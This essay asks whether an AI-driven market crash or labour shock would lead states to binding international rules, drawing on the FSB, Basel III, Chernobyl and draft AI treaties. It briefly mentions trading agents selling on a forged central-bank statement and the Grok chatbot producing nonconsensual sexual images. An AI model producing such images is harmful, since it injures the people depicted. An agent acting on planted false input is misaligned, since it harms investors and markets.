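# Would an AI-Caused Financial Crash or Labour Shock Bring Binding International Rules?

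## The kinds of shock and the kinds of rule

An AI-driven crash is a sharp fall in financial markets, or a failure of financial services, in which the behaviour, misuse or financing of artificial intelligence (AI) is a main cause. An AI labour shock is a loss of jobs to AI faster than other employers can hire the displaced workers. Because the companies and markets involved operate across borders while most law is national, either shock raises the question of whether it would push governments into agreements that bind them under international law.

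Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, that most international work on AI so far has focused on transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. They think a crisis could change that, and cite the response to the 2008 financial crisis as evidence. Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from that response, because regulators agreed new standards without a treaty and national legislatures rewrote domestic law.

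### Four kinds of shock

The remedy for any of these shocks depends on whether the damage came from an AI system's actions, from the money invested in AI, or from AI's effect on the economy. A rule about how trading models behave would not help a lender that had financed too many data centres.

Trading systems may drive prices down together. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 group of major economies, explains in a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), that when many firms rely on the same models, data or infrastructure, they tend to act alike and so can deepen a fall that has already begun. Suppose twenty fund managers license one model, and it reads an ambiguous central-bank statement as a reason to sell. Each sale lowers the price, which gives the other nineteen a further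 reason to sell. The AI's behaviour is the cause here, even though no copy has malfunctioned. Simpler trading programs took part in something similar during the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour.

A cyberattack or the failure of a supplier may stop financial services, so that payments do not clear and customers cannot reach their accounts. In an attack, the cause is misuse of AI. The FSB notes that some advanced models can find and exploit security flaws on their own, which leaves defenders less time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. Attacks can spread quickly even without AI. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 affected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day.

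Supplier failures are harder to classify. Banks depend on a few companies for cloud computing, chips and models (regulators call such a supplier a critical third party). A bad update to a popular model would count as AI's behaviour. A flood at a data centre could cut off just as many banks, but it would not count because nothing would be wrong with the models.

The value of AI companies may also collapse, along with the value of the debt that pays for their data centres. This shock would come from the companies' finances rather than from AI's behaviour. A developer that has borrowed to build could earn less than expected and default, leaving its lenders so short of capital that they stop lending to firms unrelated to AI. In August, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey (2026), warned in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that markets remained vulnerable to a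 disorderly correction. The FSB's members discussed the debt when they met in Basel in November. They saw a risk of default if AI valuations or earnings fell short of expectations, according to a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞, in *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026).

Finally, jobs may disappear faster than people can find new ones. Again, no system has to malfunction, because the harm comes from AI doing what its buyers wanted. One large insurer in the FSB's report receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary underwriting assessment. Staff used to need a business day for a simple case and two or three days for a complex one. An AI system now drafts the assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriters review it. The FSB mentions no dismissals there, and one insurer working faster would not cause a shock, but thousands of employers making the same change within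 the same two years could. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects AI to affect almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, though that includes jobs AI makes easier as well as jobs it removes.

Any of these events can set off another. Wilkinson and colleagues expect AI crises to cascade, for example from a cyberattack to a market panic. But the scenarios they list as most likely all involve attackers misusing AI, AI malfunctioning, or societies relying too heavily on a few systems. The list includes neither a debt collapse nor mass unemployment, so their case for binding rules, even if it holds after a trading spiral or an outage, does not automatically apply to those two.

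### What could follow

The strongest outcome would be a treaty, a written agreement that binds the states that ratify it. Disasters have produced treaties before. Wilkinson and colleagues recount that after the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, states agreed to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked.

Binding law can also be regional. The European Union passes regulations and directives that bind its member states, and it has sometimes based them on voluntary arrangements. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021) traces how loose cooperation between bank supervisors became EU law. Such law does not bind the US or Chinese governments, though a foreign company that sells in Europe may have to follow it.

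Soft law is a standard, principle or commitment that states or their regulators agree on without creating a legal obligation between states. A domestic fix is a rule one country makes for its own markets or workers. The usual example is a circuit breaker, which halts or limits trading when prices move too far too fast.

A shock may also change nothing. A crisis opens what political scientists call a policy window, a short period in which previously blocked measures become possible, but the window closes when attention moves on or another crisis arrives. Or the shock may turn states against one another. Governments attributed WannaCry to a group with links to North Korea, and a government that traced a banking outage to a rival's hackers might well impose sanctions before it sought a treaty.

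Several of these outcomes can occur together. After 2008 the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a domestic statute, while bank supervisors from many countries agreed on Basel III, a set of soft-law standards for the capital and liquid assets that banks must hold. A government can therefore mount a large response to a crash without taking on any new legal duty to other governments.

### The institutions

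The G20 is a forum of major economies whose leaders began meeting during the 2008 crisis. It issues declarations and gives political direction, but it cannot legislate.

The G20 set up the FSB in 2009. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China, and they decide by consensus. They promise to apply international financial standards and undergo peer review, but under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) none of this creates legal rights or obligations.

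The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the standards for banks. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or bank supervisors, according to *International organizations* by KNF, the Polish financial regulator. Its counterpart for securities markets, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), issues non-binding principles. IOSCO began in 1983, when eleven regulators from North and South America agreed to turn their regional association into an international body (Rogge 2022).

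The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency for work, and it represents governments, employers and trade unions. Its conventions bind the states that ratify them. After a labour shock, governments could therefore work through an institution that already makes treaties, whereas the FSB, the Basel Committee and IOSCO make none.

### Hard law and soft law

Many lawyers distinguish hard law from soft law only by whether it binds states. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, describe this binary view, in which soft law has no formal force but may lead to hard law later.

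A finer scheme comes from five scholars of law and international relations, among them Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, grade a rule on three scales. Obligation is the degree to which the rule legally binds a state, so that the procedures and remedies of international law apply to a breach. Precision is how clearly the rule specifies the conduct that it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states hand to a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each scale can vary without the others. Law is hard when all three are high, or at least obligation and delegation, and the weaker mixtures shade into soft law. Some of their gradings show the range:

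| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property (TRIPs) | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Technical standards | Low | High | Low |

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty that binds its parties to detailed rules, but it gave no outside body much authority to carry them out. Basel III differs from it mainly on obligation, because under the *Charter* of the Basel Committee (BCBS), the Committee's decisions "do not have legal force". The standard is precise and requires a bank to hold common equity, roughly its shareholders' money, worth at least 4.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Delegation is low, since the Committee reviews how members apply the standard but cannot impose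 a ruling on a country or punish it. Basel III therefore belongs with the technical standards in the last row.

A binding treaty can also require very little. The IMF's founding treaty is legally binding, but Abbott and colleagues point out that its Article IV requires members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, with due regard to their circumstances. Most arms-control treaties let a state withdraw once it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. If governments signed a treaty after a crash, its wording would determine how much it constrained them.

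Legal obligation adds remedies. When one state breaks a treaty, a state harmed by the breach can bring a legal claim, demand reparation and, within limits, retaliate lawfully. When a country drops a Basel rule, the others can complain and apply political pressure, but they have no legal case. Governments often prefer non-binding rules when they disagree about the substance or guard their autonomy closely. But a weak agreement can be strengthened later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained mostly general terms, and the Montreal Protocol added exact rules two years later.

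### How a non-binding standard becomes law at home

An international banking standard can bind every large bank in the world without binding any state. The members of the Basel Committee agree on a text by consensus, and its charter commits them to implementing the text in their own jurisdictions by a set date, through their usual rule-making processes. A parliament or regulator then writes the standard into national law, sometimes on stricter terms, since Basel standards are minimums. A bank that falls short must then answer to its national supervisor and, if necessary, to a court. The Committee also reviews members' rules against the original text. But only the banks have a legal duty, which they owe to their own state, so a government that later loosens the rule does not break a treaty.

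*Compliance with International Soft Law*, a study of how 107 countries treated the first Basel agreement of 1988, found that market forces explain some of the decisions to adopt it, which fits the idea that countries comply to protect their reputation. Democracies were consistently more likely to put the agreement into effect, and there was weaker evidence that corruption and divided government were associated with less compliance. These findings may not extend to a standard on AI, because investors can look up a bank's capital but cannot easily see how well it governs its models.

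The FSB's current work on AI in finance stops short of even this kind of standard. The Basel Committee divides its output into standards, guidelines and sound practices, and it expects members to write only the standards into law. For AI, the FSB chose to issue twelve "sound practices", on matters such as board oversight, human supervision of AI systems and dependence on outside suppliers. In its June 2026 draft, the FSB said it did not intend to set an international standard, and the final report came out that October (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*).

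### The question and three answers

On one view, a severe enough AI-driven financial crash or labour shock would lead states to accept binding rules on AI, meaning legal obligations to one another. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the response to a crisis could bring "rapid, binding and international governance change", provided that governments, international bodies and companies have prepared for it.

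States might instead coordinate without binding themselves. The G20 would instruct the FSB and the Basel Committee to draft standards, and national authorities would turn those into law, much as they did after 2008.

The third view is that even this is too hopeful. Each country would use its existing powers to repair its own markets or protect its own workers, and international agreement would come late or not at all.

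## The case that a severe shock would bring binding rules

Wilkinson and colleagues start from a deadlock over international AI rules. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little by accepting international limits on them. China cannot accept inspections that would let outsiders examine confidential training processes and model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Britain and other middle powers want AI investment more than rules, and many poorer countries care most about access to the technology. The UN works by consensus, so its agreements tend to include only what the least willing government will accept. Regulators are also short of money. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which Wilkinson and colleagues put at less than the major private labs spend in a week.

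Supporters of this view do not expect better summits to produce binding rules, but they think a crisis might, because it would make inaction harder to defend. Before a crash, a finance minister who proposes limits on AI trading hears complaints from banks and technology companies and gets no thanks from voters, who have not yet lost anything. After a crash, the same minister has to explain why nobody acted. Governments must then decide quickly, which gives opponents less time to organise, and emergency powers let ministers and central bankers bypass people who could normally block them. Governments also start to see cooperation as a way out of the crisis instead of a concession to rivals.

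The clearest precedent is Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Swedish nuclear workers detected the radiation two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted the accident. By 26 September states had adopted a convention requiring them to warn one another of nuclear accidents whose effects may cross borders. It took effect a month later and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. A companion convention covers emergency assistance.

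The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect* that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He is less hopeful about AI because governments have struggled to act on climate change despite a fairly clear scientific consensus, and on AI he sees no consensus and even less willingness to coordinate.

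### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of the policy window from interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He described three largely independent streams: problems that have caught officials' attention, proposals that specialists refine for years whether or not anyone in power is interested, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A window opens when the streams come together. Policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for people who use the window to push a favoured proposal, usually need one that already exists because the window is short.

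A sudden disaster can bring a problem to officials' attention. Kingdon called this a focusing event, and Thomas Birkland later tightened the definition. In *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*, Mowl (2005) summarises Birkland's focusing event as one that is rare and sudden, does harm or reveals possible future harm, concentrates that harm in one area or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which had quite different results. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in the US Congress over clean-up legislation. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had less concrete results, which Birkland connects with its intangible effects and an already highly polarised political arena.

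A market crash fits most of the definition because it is sudden and rare, and ministers learn of it at the same time as the public. Job losses fit less well if they build up over two years, but Kingdon also described a slower route, in which a worsening indicator such as the unemployment rate puts a problem on the agenda.

Kingdon's theory has trouble explaining why so many policy fields stay the same for decades when so much could disturb them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's answer, which is that stable fields have "policy monopolies" that control both how people define an issue and which institutions handle it. Large change comes when a monopoly breaks down. This weakens the case that a crash would lead to a treaty on AI, because central banks and financial regulators already have something like a monopoly over financial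 crises and would probably define a crash as a financial stability problem. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves report the criticism that the response to the 2008 crisis entrenched these officials' dominance.

### What makes a crisis productive

Wilkinson and colleagues use their case studies to identify four factors that determine how much change a crisis brings.

Governments first have to interpret the crash, either as one firm's faulty software, which calls for a fine, or as a danger they all share, which may justify a joint response. The response will then stall unless somebody has the authority to decide and others accept that authority as legitimate. Decisions also need existing channels, such as legal mandates, international forums and emergency procedures, because crises speed up the use of these but rarely create them. Finally, the main players' incentives have to stay aligned after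 the emergency, or the companies and governments that dislike the new rules will wait and then undo them.

The financial crisis of 2008 is their model of success, and they attribute the outcome to four features:

- All the major economies suffered bank failures and frozen credit at once, so they had similar reasons to cooperate.
- Officials understood how financial contagion spreads and had a common vocabulary for it.
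- Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed.
- Emergency powers concentrated decisions in a few hands.

Their conclusion is that infrastructure and economic crises which hit all the major powers alike offer the best prospects for comprehensive governance.

Some of these conditions were missing in their other cases. After the WannaCry attack, Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. COVID-19 was far more severe, with more than 7 million officially recorded deaths, yet governments disputed where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. The resulting treaty, the Pandemic Agreement of 2025, took more than three years to negotiate. Wilkinson and colleagues complain that much of its critical guidance is non-binding or absent, including on fair access to vaccines.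 A severe shock can therefore lead to a treaty even when conditions are poor, but the treaty may impose few obligations.

Nuclear power offers a closer comparison. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments responded with a non-binding action plan.

### Treaties drafted in advance

If the political window after a shock is short and a treaty takes years to negotiate, the obvious remedy is to draft the treaty beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues call such texts "off-the-shelf" and give an example from the ozone regime. The United States led the drafting of an amendment to the Montreal Protocol to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before enough governments were willing to adopt it. When the politics changed, states could agree relatively quickly on what became the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

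They think governments must settle the core of a draft beforehand, including the main obligations, the wording and, in general terms, how to manage compliance. The rest should be modular, so that negotiators can pick the parts that suit the crisis, and the draft should rely at least partly on existing enforcement machinery. Governments might find this easier in calm times because they could agree on a text without signing it, and leave the hardest questions about sovereignty and cost for later. They could also agree on red lines, meaning levels or types of AI risk that they consider unacceptable, and decide in advance what a breach would trigger. Some preparation needs no treaty. The FSB, for instance, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

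Full drafts of binding AI agreements already exist, though not for finance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a scale that many near-frontier models had already passed by 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. To make cheating difficult, states would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says it can appear quickly, and mentions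 "an alarming crisis or near miss" as one possible cause.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a milder treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Public AI safety institutes would audit models above a threshold of computing power, and governments would have to pause development of any model the institutes judged too dangerous. They too suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report AI incidents now to build up the evidence.

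### A crash measured against five conditions

The historical cases suggest that a disaster is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions already hold: capable institutions, a clear cause, harm across borders, political alignment and an available solution. This is a rough pattern from a handful of cases, but it can help assess whether a financial shock would bring binding rules.

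Suppose several dozen investment funds use trading agents that run on the same two AI models. The agents treat a forged central-bank statement as genuine and sell at the same time. Share prices in New York fall by 18 per cent before the exchanges halt trading, a large broker fails overnight, and the next morning banks in London, Tokyo and Shanghai cannot collect what it owes them.

Harm across borders is the easiest condition for such a shock to meet. Three Mile Island released very little radiation and led to reforms inside the United States, whereas Chernobyl contaminated other countries and led to international conventions. A crash that reversed within the hour would resemble Three Mile Island. But Wilkinson and colleagues also require the harm to fall equally on all the major powers, so that none can blame another or see an advantage. A collapse in the value of AI companies might fail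 that test, because so many of those companies, and probably many of their investors, are American.

Finance also has more capable institutions than almost any other field that AI affects. In 1986 the IAEA had both nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and its members included both sides in the Cold War. The FSB and the Basel Committee have expertise and bring US and Chinese officials into regular contact, but they produce standards rather than treaties. This could even make a treaty less likely, since ministers under pressure could turn to standards as a faster option.

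The cause would be harder to establish than in 1986, when investigators could trace the fallout to one reactor. In the imagined crash, they would have to separate the forger's part from the models' errors, the funds' decision to rely on those models, and the ordinary panic selling that followed. Each company involved would have reason to blame another, and governments might blame each other if the forger turned out to work for a foreign state.

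Political alignment is the most doubtful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper about the race to build artificial general intelligence, gives a reason to think that fear alone would not supply it. In simplified form, suppose that a country which launches first wins a prize W if its system is safe, which has probability p, and otherwise suffers a disaster that costs D. If it holds back, its rival launches. The country then receives a much smaller benefit S if the rival's system is safe, which has probability q, and otherwise suffers the same disaster. Launching first is worth pW − (1 − p)D and holding back is worth qS − (1 − q)D. The advantage of launching first is therefore:

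pW − qS + (p − q)D

If both systems are equally safe, p equals q and D drops out, so an accident that makes everyone more afraid of disaster doesn't change the incentive to race. If each government trusts its own engineers more than its rival's, p is larger than q, and a higher D becomes a reason to hurry. The paper makes an exception for an accident severe enough to bring in new liability rules or an agreement to share the winner's profits, since these would change the payoffs themselves.

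This argument is weaker against rules for trading systems, because a government could restrict those systems without slowing its AI companies. It applies fully to limits on frontier models. A crash would therefore do the least to bring about those limits, which are the rules Scher and colleagues most want.

A smaller scandal also provides some evidence. The chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, including images of children, and almost nobody defended this. Indonesia banned Grok, Britain's communications regulator demanded answers and California's attorney general invoked state law. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* calls it an easy case that still drew no coordinated response. Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly reply that they have a different sort of crisis in mind, since this one threatened no country's economy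 and each government could act against the service on its own territory.

The available solutions to a market crash include circuit breakers, higher capital requirements and stricter checks on suppliers, but a country can adopt all of them without a treaty. The drafts that would bind states deal with a different problem. MIRI's text limits the training of new models and leaves existing ones in use, so the funds in the example could have complied with it and still all sold at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical "warning shot" after which the United States and China restrict training, but the trigger is an AI system that governments have to shut down and delete. Job losses are a less clear case. Scher and colleagues think that a halt would help against mass unemployment, while Scholefield and colleagues leave out the labour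 market because the proposals they reviewed do not directly apply to it.

### Large reforms and no treaty

The 2008 crisis had every feature that Wilkinson and colleagues look for, and it led to large reforms but no global treaty. They count it as a success because they are asking whether a crisis leads to lasting governance, and the FSB and Basel III have lasted. They also use evidence from finance to argue that economic shocks offer the best prospects. But their central claim includes binding rules, and their evidence that shocks lead to those comes from nuclear safety after Chernobyl. None of their cases shows an economic shock leading governments to adopt binding global rules.

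The best reply is that preparation could change the outcome. Crises speed up whatever is ready, which in 2008 was a set of committees that write standards. The Chernobyl conventions are a precedent. The IAEA had drawn up guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting radioactive releases in 1983 and 1984, and its published record of the negotiations prints earlier guidelines alongside the working drafts of 1986. These non-binding texts helped make binding ones possible within a few months of the disaster. The FSB's sound practices on AI could conceivably do the same. Finance may also be a favourable field for treaties. Scholefield and colleagues cite research which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement.

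Still, the precedents for preparation are easier cases than a treaty on AI. The Kigali Amendment added to a treaty that states had already obeyed for decades, and AI in finance has no such treaty to amend. A research institute's draft is also far from a text whose main terms governments have already agreed. For governments to reach that point, the United States and China would have to negotiate seriously before the crisis, which the deadlock prevents. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments could begin informally at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session the UN set for July 2026 in Geneva. UN Today welcomed the dialogue but did not expect a binding global regime soon. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* separately asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Chesterman, writing in the same year, still described international responses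 to AI as overwhelmingly non-binding.

Wilkinson and colleagues are cautious about how far preparation can go. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" and think globally binding action to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis is decades away at best.

A narrower treaty is easier to imagine. The 1986 nuclear accident conventions required states to warn and help one another without regulating how they built reactors. After a crash, governments could agree to report serious AI failures in their financial systems, preserve trading records and help foreign investigators. They could ratify such a treaty without restricting their AI companies.

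## The case that states would coordinate without binding themselves

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, governments had about as strong a motive for a treaty on finance as they are ever likely to have, but they did not write one. People who expect states to coordinate without taking on new legal duties think the same would happen after an AI-driven crash.

On this view, a response without binding international rules could still be strong. The standards that followed the 2008 crisis, which were agreed without a treaty, more than doubled the minimum amount of shareholders' money that large banks must hold. Regulators agreed on the figure within two years of Lehman's failure. A treaty would have taken longer, so it would have needed to offer some benefit that justified the delay.

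### The G20 and the Financial Stability Board

The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors had met since 1999, but its leaders did not meet until November 2008, in Washington. The older G7 group of rich democracies left out China, India and Brazil, and by then a plan for the world economy made little sense without them. The leaders met again in London in April 2009 and in Pittsburgh that September, where they made the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation.

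In London, G20 leaders replaced the Financial Stability Forum with the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The G7 had set up the Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, so that finance ministries, central banks and regulators could compare what they saw. The FSB continued this work, took in every G20 country and, according to its *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*, made peer review an obligation of membership.

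G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) through a communiqué rather than a treaty. Since 2013 it has been an association under Swiss law. Its reports open with a notice that its decisions "shall not be binding".

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) can look for weaknesses in the financial system, recommend remedies, check which countries have applied them, and report to the G20. Some of this work has practical effect despite having no legal force. Each year the FSB and the Basel Committee name the 29 or 30 banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national rules require those banks to hold extra capital. Wilkinson and colleagues explain in a Chatham House paper that a bank's score determines whether it is listed, so supervisors don't need a new political decision each time a bank grows too large.

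The FSB's membership is still narrow. It includes authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 others through regional groups (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Chatham House considers this narrow membership a serious fault of the 2008 response, because poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little say in the rules that followed. A country outside the FSB has no legal duty to follow its standards, though its banks may find it expensive not to.

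### One number, from Basel to a bank's balance sheet

The minimum for common equity shows how much regulators can achieve through non-binding agreements. Common equity, which includes the profits a bank has kept, absorbs losses first, so depositors and other lenders lose nothing until it is gone. Regulators measure it against risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe government bond.

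Under Basel II, the standard in force before the crisis, a bank needed total capital worth 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, but only 2 percentage points of that had to be common equity. Much of the rest could be debt-like instruments. In 2008 many of these did not absorb losses while the bank was still operating, and investors stopped trusting capital ratios that included them.

On 12 September 2010, almost two years after Lehman failed, the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Basel Committee agreed to raise banks' minimum common equity to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets and add a buffer of 2.5 per cent. The G20 leaders endorsed the package in Seoul in November, and the Committee published the full text in December.

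| Requirement, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Basel II | Basel III, fully phased in |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum common equity | 2% | 4.5% |
| Conservation buffer, in common equity | None | 2.5% |
| Minimum total capital, before the buffer | 8% | 8% |
| Common equity for a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets | $2 billion | $7 billion |

The real increase was larger than the table shows, because Basel III also made banks subtract more items, such as goodwill, before they counted their equity. Goodwill is the premium a bank has paid over the book value of companies it bought, and it is worth little to a bank that is failing.

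A bank below the 4.5 per cent minimum is in breach, and its supervisor can force it to raise money or shrink. A bank inside the buffer may carry on operating but has to keep more of its profits. If the bank in the table had common equity of $5.5 billion, or 5.5 per cent, it could pay out at most a fifth of its earnings in dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

None of this bound a bank until national authorities acted. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies wrote the 4.5 per cent minimum into their regulations in July 2013, using powers that Congress had already given them. A treaty would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The European Union set the same minimum in Article 92 of a regulation passed in June 2013, which applied directly in every member state. By January 2015 the full minimum was in force in both the United States and the European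 Union.

### What takes the place of a court

No tribunal can order a government to apply a Basel standard, so compliance depends on other pressures, which vary considerably in strength.

Peer review is the most formal method. The FSB reviews single countries and also single topics across all its members. The Basel Committee has run a Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme for Basel III since 2012. It first tracks whether each member has published and applied the rules on time, and posts the results online. It then sends a team from other members' authorities to compare the national text with the Basel text, clause by clause, and to estimate how much any difference matters to that country's banks. The country receives one of four public grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

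The grades have had some effect. Several countries amended their rules during their assessments and so earned a better grade. China received the top grade in 2013. In December 2014 the Committee graded the European Union materially non-compliant, partly because EU law exempted banks from holding capital against some of the risks in derivatives they had sold to companies, pension funds and governments. The EU kept that exemption. No other government penalised European banks, which continued to operate abroad much as before.

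Investors can put more pressure on a bank than assessors put on a country. Basel III phased in its requirements up to January 2019, but analysts soon began comparing banks as if the final rules already applied, and banks that looked short of capital by that measure had to pay more to borrow. Most of the largest banks met the full 7 per cent capital requirement years early.

Governments can also make access to their markets depend on the standard. In the US, a foreign bank that wants the wider range of business open to a "financial holding company" must pass a capital test. It can meet part of that test by showing that its home supervisor has adopted rules consistent with the Basel standards. Otherwise it has to persuade the Federal Reserve that its capital is comparable. EU law can instead make lending to foreign banks more expensive. If the EU has not recognised a country's supervision as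 equivalent, a European bank generally has to treat a loan to a bank there like a loan to an ordinary company, which can require more capital.

These measures give a small country with international banks a strong reason to comply, but they put much less pressure on the United States. No government is likely to shut its market to the largest American banks because Washington is late in adopting a Basel rule. Enforcement therefore depends on the large markets and works badly when one of them does not comply.

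### Why regulators prefer soft law

In trade, by contrast, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted binding obligations and a procedure for settling disputes. The legal scholar Chris Brummer examined this difference in *Why Soft Law Dominates International Finance—and not Trade* (2010). Part of his explanation is that regulators can agree on soft law without waiting for parliaments to ratify it, and can revise it when they learn that they were wrong. Brummer also thinks that lawyers underrate how strict soft law can be, because a country that ignores a financial standard may lose its reputation, its investors or its standing in international bodies.

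The subject matter helps to explain the difference. In a trade deal, one country cuts its tariff on cars because another cuts its tariff on beef, so each wants a remedy if the other cheats. A country that makes its banks safer benefits even if no other country does the same, because its own taxpayers are less likely to have to pay for a rescue. It still wants a common standard because business might otherwise move to countries with laxer rules.

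Financial rules also become outdated quickly. The Basel Committee published Basel II in 2004 and had to replace much of it six years later. If the 2 per cent minimum had been in a treaty, each government would have had to get the change ratified at home during a recession. The argument is stronger for AI, because a rule that names a particular technique could be obsolete before the last country ratified it.

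In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), the legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier argues that regulators answer to governments and voters at home, however well they get on with each other. They can cooperate easily when all of them gain from the same rule. When a rule would cost one country's firms much more than another's, their networks have no good way to share the losses or stop a member from backing out. Verdier drew on the history of the Basel Committee, IOSCO and a network of competition authorities. The article predates Basel III, so the later record is a fair test of his argument.

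Verdier's argument implies that a common form for reporting AI failures at banks would be easier to agree on than a rule that stopped banks from relying on the same two or three AI models. The form would help everyone and require a little work from each. The rule would take business from a handful of companies, most of them American, and Congress would complain to US regulators.

### Whether the system worked

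Two books from 2014 disagree about what the international response to 2008 achieved. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, argues in *The System Worked* that global economic governance did well enough to prevent a second Great Depression. World trade and output recovered much faster than they had after 1929, governments mostly refrained from raising trade barriers, and international bodies adapted quickly by bringing in the large emerging economies. Drezner argues that people think the system failed partly because the crisis hit hardest in the rich countries where most commentators live, and partly because they blame global institutions for mistakes that national governments and the EU made.

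Eric Helleiner, who studies the politics of international finance, argues in *The Status Quo Crisis* that the 2008 financial crisis, the worst since the 1930s, changed strikingly little. In his account, the G20 summits mattered less to the rescue than the Federal Reserve, which lent dollars to fourteen foreign central banks through swap lines (agreements to exchange currencies for a time). These loans peaked at more than $550 billion in December 2008. The United States arranged them itself, and no international body could have made it do so. The dollar kept its dominant role, and the new financial standards adjusted the market-friendly pre-crisis approach without replacing it.

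Helleiner is especially doubtful about the FSB because it has few staff, cannot compel anyone, and is not so different from the Forum it replaced. Timothy Geithner, then US Treasury Secretary, had called the FSB a fourth pillar of the world economic order, beside the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO.

Drezner and Helleiner are partly measuring different things. Drezner asks whether the world avoided a depression, while Helleiner asks whether the crisis changed who holds power and on what terms. A reader could accept both accounts and conclude that governments contained the damage with existing institutions, then improved those institutions somewhat. Neither book offers much support for expecting a treaty. If Drezner is right, leaders remember that soft law was good enough and have less reason to attempt binding rules after the next crash. Helleiner's account, if right,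 implies that even a shock on the scale of 2008 was too small to make states give up control.

They also wrote too early to know whether countries would keep their promises. In 2014 countries were still phasing in the Basel III minimums, and the last part of the package did not yet exist.

### Fifteen years of compliance

At the G20's request, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) has since reviewed its own record. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, leads the work with senior officials from its member institutions. The FSB's interim report, *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), draws together earlier published assessments. It found that countries had applied the reforms agreed soon after the crisis most fully, and later ones much less evenly.

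| Reform | Agreed | State of implementation in the 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and central clearing of privately traded derivatives | 2009 | Largely complete, with gaps in small markets |
| First Basel III package | 2010 | Widely adopted, in many cases well after the deadline |
| Last Basel III package | 2017 | Incomplete, with material gaps in large markets |
| Proposals to make money market funds safer | 2021 | Partial |
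| Framework for crypto-assets and stablecoins | 2023 | Few countries had finished their stablecoin rules |

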